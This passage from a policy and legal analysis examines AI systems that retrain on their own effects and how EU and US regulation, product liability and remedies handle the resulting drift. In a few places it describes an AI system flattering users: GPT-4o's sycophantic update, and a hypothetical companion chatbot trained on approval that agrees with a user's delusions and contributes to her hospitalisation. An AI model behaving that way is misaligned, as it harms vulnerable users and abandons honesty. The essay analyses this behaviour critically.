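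CERRE otherwise wants routine updates to remain exempt. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that exemption, gave support or input to its research series, although CERRE says they are not responsible for the paper's contents. The proposal for periodic reviews is more persuasive because it goes against those companies' interests.

Official guidance has been slow to arrive. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) aren't binding and explain only how to decide whether a system is high-risk. They leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. In June, CERRE still described the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

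### Who takes over the provider's duties?

If the retailer's retraining is a substantial modification, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of the modified tool. The vendor is no longer its provider but must help the retailer comply. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. A vendor that doesn't cooperate can now face a fine. A vendor that knows its tool can create a feedback loop should have to tell the retailer.

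This handover may come too late, because a feedback loop can take months to affect compliance. The retailer might become the provider by retraining in March and not learn until December that the tool had become less accurate for older applicants. The vendor might not know either, since, according to CERRE, a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to notify the original provider.

Article 72 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their life after release, including how they interact with other AI systems where relevant. CERRE gives another example of such an interaction, in which a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another, from a different vendor, to raise the alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The second system uses the first one's risk scores to set its alarm thresholds.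 If the first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, the alarm system will receive scores unlike those its vendor tested, and may work less well even though it hasn't changed. If the first vendor then retrains on those patients' outcomes, the two systems form a hidden feedback loop.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. But Article 72 doesn't cover the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement agencies, and a police force might well argue that its patrol logs are sensitive. Without those logs, the vendor can't tell whether its software has distorted the crime records.

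### Old systems can keep retraining

The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment doesn't say whether retraining counts as a change of design. The bank could argue that it doesn't, because the model's inputs, purpose and training method are unchanged. If regulators accept this, a credit model released in November 2027 could retrain on its own decisions indefinitely without coming under the rule on feedback loops. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

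This exemption makes sense for a lift or a medical scanner, which will work next year much as it does now, but far less for a model whose behaviour depends on data it helps to produce. The Commission could fix the problem by stating in its guidance that regular retraining ends the exemption.

### Which feedback loops do the rules cover?

Article 15 covers only some of the systems in which researchers have studied feedback loops.

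| System | Is it high-risk? | Main EU rules on its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring and hiring | Yes | AI Act, from December 2027 |
| Medical models | Yes, if they are devices that need outside assessment, or safety components of such devices | AI Act, from August 2028, and medical device law |
| Patrol forecasts for places | Possibly not | No specific rule on feedback loops |
| Recommenders on very large platforms | Usually not | Digital Services Act |
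| General-purpose chatbots | Not unless someone gives them a high-risk purpose | AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people loans as a high-risk use, and it also lists a ban on certain predictions that an individual will commit a crime. The National Law Review includes law enforcement among the areas to which the December 2027 date applies. But Annex III's law enforcement entries mostly cover tools that assess people or evidence. PredPol, one of the best-known examples of a feedback loop, ranked places and did not assess individuals, so a similar product might not count as high-risk, and the rule on feedback loops might not apply to it.

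The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, pose to elections, fundamental rights and public health, among other things. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Parliament and Council say in the 2026 amendment that these assessments and audits come first when regulators examine AI on such a platform, but the AI Office can still enforce the AI Act afterwards.

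This fits recommenders better than Article 15 does, because it covers effects on society as well as biased outputs. Platforms must also assess a new feature before release if it is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Facebook's 2018 ranking change would probably have required such an assessment. But a platform may retrain its model hundreds of times between annual audits, and retraining that adds no feature may not prompt a new assessment.

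The rules on substantial modification are hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots because, as CERRE points out, these systems have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version against. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, would not have needed a new assessment under these rules.

### Two American approaches

In late 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks.

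The EU's exemption for changes determined in advance is similar, but the FDA itself reviews the plan. Among stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU, only biometric ones currently need an outside assessor. A company that sells credit-scoring software therefore assesses its own product and decides how much future change to include. CERRE calls this a strategic choice. The company would be tempted to describe the permitted changes as broadly as possible. Doing so wouldn't exempt it from Article 15, but a regulator would probably discover a breach only after it had harmed people.

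American banks have more freedom. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

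The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would therefore apply to an ordinary credit model. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on the excluded systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

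Even the stricter 2011 guidance could miss feedback loops. It told banks to compare their models' predictions with actual outcomes, but this would never have revealed that a model was wrongly refusing a whole group, because refused applicants have no outcomes to compare.

### Can a regulator approve drift in advance?

A manufacturer that plans to retrain a device on scans from a new type of machine can collect such scans and test the new version before release. A provider whose system changes its own data can't do this, because the data for the fifth version don't exist until people have reacted to the fourth. A regulator that approves a range of future versions of such a system is therefore approving them before anyone has seen their effects.

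A regulator can still approve limits and tests, but a limit on accuracy alone could allow a harmful model. In the earlier radiotherapy example, measured accuracy rose while survival fell, so a plan that allowed any update that maintained accuracy would have allowed the harmful update. The plan would need to limit the harm itself, as measured against a holdout group. The AI Act doesn't specifically require such a group.

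The limits must also apply to the total change since launch. Suppose the patrol software's plan let each retraining move up to 25 patrols in 1,000. The software would stay within this limit even as one district's share climbed to 90%. If the plan instead required a review once a district's share had moved more than five percentage points since launch, the review would come in the fourth month. The district would then have about 47 patrols too many, compared with about 376 after two years.

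Crime might really have moved to that district, and the software would then be right to send more patrols there. Reaching the limit should therefore pause retraining and start an investigation to find out whether the system is at fault. A plan could also require the provider to estimate the strength of the feedback by comparing successive versions, which in simple cases can reveal a runaway loop after two retrainings.

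Advance approval can work on these terms only for providers that can measure their effects. By the earlier calculations, a small lender may have too few borrowers to do this alone. If it can't pool its results with other users of the same model, it can't tell whether it has stayed within an approved range, and a regulator would have good reason to make it stop retraining on its own decisions until it can.

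## Who pays when the fault appears after release?

Regulators can fine a provider or stop it from retraining, but that doesn't compensate the people its system has already harmed. Those people usually have to bring a claim, and manufacturers have long had a strong defence against claims about faults that appear only after release.

### Safe when it left the factory

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they weren't careless. Under the EU's 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid paying by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. This makes sense for ordinary goods. If a garage fits faulty brakes to a sound car, the carmaker shouldn't have to pay for any crash the brakes cause.

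The defence is poorly suited to a model that retrains on its own effects. The provider could argue that the version released in January was safe and that the fault developed by June, and it could cite good launch test results as support. The defence would then give the provider the most protection from liability for harms that those tests could never have found.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and limits the defence that a defect arose after release. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer can't use the defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to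 the product, or is merely able to supply updates.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. If the manufacturer keeps control after release, the relevant moment for judging the product is when that control ends, which may never happen for a chatbot that runs on its provider's own servers.

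The 1985 rules still apply to products on the market before 9 December 2026. A company that released a chatbot in 2025 could therefore argue that the chatbot is still the same product, however often the company has retrained it. A claimant could reply that a substantially modified version is a new product. The Directive's articles clearly support the claimant only on the time limit for claims, which restarts after a substantial modification.

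### A chatbot trained on approval

Suppose a German company releases a companion chatbot in March 2027 after it passes every safety test. Each week, the company retrains it on the replies that users liked. By the summer of 2028 the chatbot has learned to agree with users who believe their families are plotting against them. One of these users breaks off contact with her family, loses her job and needs hospital treatment for a psychotic illness.

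Her illness qualifies as damage, because Article 6 includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". She can claim for the cost of treatment and her lost earnings, and for her suffering as far as German law allows. The company's terms of service can't exclude this liability.

She must show that the chatbot was defective. Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better version exists, so proving that the 2027 version was safer isn't enough. But she can argue that people are entitled to expect a companion chatbot not to reinforce delusions, and that the company knew the chatbot would keep learning from approval. The company can't defend itself by arguing that the fault arose after release, because it made every update.

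The company could still use the state-of-knowledge defence. This applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available at release or while the company controlled the product. The test is objective, so the company's own ignorance doesn't count. In 2028, the company would struggle to argue that the danger was undiscoverable, because the experiments with a therapy chatbot and simulated users date from 2024 and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery from 2025. Having too few users to measure the harm would probably not excuse the company either, since that is a limit on its own data.

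The company might also blame the users whose approval trained the chatbot. Under Article 13, the acts of third parties don't reduce a manufacturer's liability, so the company couldn't use other people's ratings as a defence. A court may reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, but it would be harsh to treat her approval of the chatbot's replies as fault when she was already ill.

Time limits could be a greater problem for slower harms. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after release, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. If an update injured someone nine years after release and they sued two years later, the claim could be too late, unless the update was a substantial modification. Retraining might not qualify if the company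 had planned for it in its initial risk assessment, so planning for it could leave users with less time to sue.

### Getting the evidence

The claimant has her own conversations, but the company has the reward settings, the test results and the earlier versions. Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

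A company that deleted its old versions or never kept a holdout group may have little to disclose. The penalty for withholding evidence doesn't clearly cover evidence that a company chose not to create. The claimant would then have to rely on Article 10(4). It requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulties in proving them and shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

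Courts also presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act's rule on feedback loops could therefore help a patient injured by a high-risk medical model. It probably wouldn't help the chatbot's user, because an ordinary companion chatbot isn't usually high-risk.

Even when the defect is clear, it can be hard to prove that it injured a particular person. In the earlier radiotherapy example, six-month survival among patients with fast-growing tumours fell from 40% to 25%. Of every 100 such patients, 75 now die within six months, and 60 of those would have died anyway. The new policy caused the other 15 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular death is 15 in 75, or 20%.

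If a court found the hospital's model defective, Article 10(3) would help the families by requiring the court to presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect. The provider would reply that four in five of these patients would have died anyway. The Directive doesn't settle whether such a statistic is enough to rebut the presumption. The chatbot's user is in a stronger position because her conversations may show step by step how the system encouraged her beliefs.

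### When the customer does the retraining

Suppose the company instead sells the chatbot to a clinic, which retrains it on its own patients' ratings. If the company supplied the retraining feature or agreed to its use, the change is within the company's control and the company remains liable. If the clinic substantially modifies the chatbot outside the company's control and then puts it into use, Article 8(2) makes the clinic liable as a manufacturer. The clinic can avoid liability if the defect lies in a part that its modification didn't affect.

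This could leave a gap. If the clinic retrained the chatbot without permission, the company could no longer update it, and the change was not substantial, then the company might use the old defence and the clinic might not count as a manufacturer. The patient would then have to prove under national law that the clinic was careless. If the company and the clinic are both liable, Article 12 lets the patient recover the full amount from either one.

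### Different rules in different countries

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws. If a country is late in passing them, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and may have to claim against the state instead. Less than four months before the 9 December 2026 deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

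Germany's parliament passed its product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

The laws will also differ in content. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-knowledge defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. The chatbot's user might therefore have a better chance in Finland than in Germany, even though the Directive is meant to prevent most national differences.

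### Harms that don't count as damage

The Directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. *Agents IA* (2026), from the trade publication ActuIA, points out that financial loss alone isn't covered. In the earlier lending example, the bank refuses 850 people a year who would have repaid. They could not claim for the lost loans under the Directive, even if an audit clearly traced the refusals to a feedback loop. A resident who was stopped repeatedly because patrol software had distorted the crime records could not claim for the stops either.

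The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over AI under national fault rules by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. It could have made the harm from an unfair loan refusal easier to prove where national law already allowed a claim, but it would not have made such a refusal a new ground for compensation.

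The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The withdrawal became official that October, when the Commission published its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn 2022 proposal on AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules while the centre-right opposed more regulation. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on national governments' reluctance and said that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some aspects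 of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued that its fines may punish a company without compensating its victims. He is right about this gap, but reviving the 2022 proposal would only partly fill it.

### Can a refused borrower claim discrimination?

Discrimination law covers some of the harms that product liability leaves out. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to services, which occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. It doesn't require intent, so it suits harms from feedback loops well, provided that the people a model excludes mostly share a characteristic the law protects.

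American lending law had a similar rule, known as the effects test or disparate impact. It could prohibit a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. If the group that the bank refuses were mostly Black, applicants could have argued that test loans, which would have made a profit in the earlier example, were a less harmful way to meet the bank's need.

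In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed this test from its regulation on equal credit. According to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact. The change took effect on 21 July, but Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement.

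Under the new rule, a lender that uses a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it designs or applies the criterion as a proxy in order to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The rule therefore excludes almost every feedback loop in lending. The bank in the example refuses the group by mistake, so it has no such intention.

The rule also makes it harder to remedy a model's exclusion of a group, because for-profit lenders may no longer choose participants in special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups by race, national origin or sex. A bank that discovered its model was excluding Black applicants couldn't use such a programme to direct test loans to them. It could still make test loans to a random selection of everyone its model rejected, but it would need more loans to learn as much about Black applicants.

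Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some state laws for other credit, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC. It adds that a court could reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that this was the second such lawsuit. Mortgage lenders have also challenged a state protection, asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new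 disparate-impact rule* (2026).

In hiring, an applicant may be able to sue the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's widely used screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that a vendor could be liable as an agent of employers that had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated.

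The agency argument matters for feedback loops because one vendor may screen applicants for thousands of employers. Each employer sees only its own applicants, but the vendor may control the retraining and be able to see the whole pattern. If only employers could be liable, each could point out that its own numbers were too small to reveal a problem.

### Suing over a platform's design

Some American claimants have sued social media companies for negligence, arguing that features designed to hold people's attention harmed them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded damages to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Her case was a test case for many similar claims, but the verdict doesn't bind the juries that hear them.

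One advantage of negligence law for a changing system is that a claimant can challenge the company's conduct at any point, even if the platform was safe at launch. A claimant would look for internal research showing when the company learned of a danger, such as Facebook's 2019 report on how political parties were responding to its ranking. But a negligence claim normally requires someone who suffered an injury, and the parties' negative posts harmed political debate more than any identifiable person.

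### When the state is responsible

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which benefit applications to check, and a lack of Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score.

Amnesty International described the model as self-learning, but a feedback loop would also have required the authority to retrain it on the results of checks the model had prompted. Much of the harm also had other causes, including the strict recovery of whole benefits over small errors and investigations that treated groups of parents as suspects. The scandal is therefore better evidence about how states answer for such harm than about drift.

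The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, though the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, but this mostly moved money between public bodies. The state also offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. The new Directive would not have helped them, since a wrongful repayment demand isn't damage under Article 6. A tax authority that builds its own model for official use is also unlikely to be putting a product into service "in the course of a commercial activity", as the Directive requires.

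### What would undo the drift?

Payment compensates for past harm but doesn't stop the model from retraining on its own effects. A court could instead order the company to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app accused of misleading users about face recognition, to delete models it had built with their photos. Deletion takes away something the company gained unlawfully, but, like a rollback, it leaves any distorted records in place, and the next model could learn from them.

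In the invented patrol example, the software sends 90% of patrols to Southside by month 24, although the right share is 52.4%. If a court orders the vendor to restore an equal split but leaves the updating rule unchanged, Southside's share returns to 90% after another 23 months.

Repairing the data works much better here. If the vendor divides each district's recorded offences by its number of patrols, the next update sends Southside the right share of patrols. But this repair requires accurate patrol logs, which Los Angeles did not have.

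| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Losses of people who can prove them | The model, the records and the loop |
| Deleting or restoring a model | The current version's behaviour | Distorted records and changed people |
| Correcting the records | Distortions that logs can identify | Outcomes that nobody recorded |
| Collecting new outcomes | Gaps left by refusals | Harm already done to those refused |

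A bank that has refused loans to a whole group has no repayment records for that group, so it would have to make new loans to fix the fault. A recommender that has changed people's opinions is a harder problem, because pushing users back towards their old views would be another attempt to influence them. The company could stop the influence and tell users what happened, but a court shouldn't order it to reverse their opinions.

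Compensation also needs to work when nobody can tell which members of a group were harmed. In the radiotherapy example, a fund could pay all 75 families a fifth of full compensation. The provider would then pay as much as full compensation for 15 deaths, the number its model caused. However, 60 families would receive money for deaths the model didn't cause, and the other 15 would receive far too little. The Directive doesn't provide for such an arrangement. Article 8(5) lets countries use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody can be held liable or those liable are insolvent.

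Deleting a harmful model can conflict with other remedies. It may destroy evidence that other victims need to prove their claims, and an auditor may need the old versions to work out which records to correct. Before ordering deletion, a court should require the company to give an independent auditor a copy of every version and the logs that show which records each one influenced.
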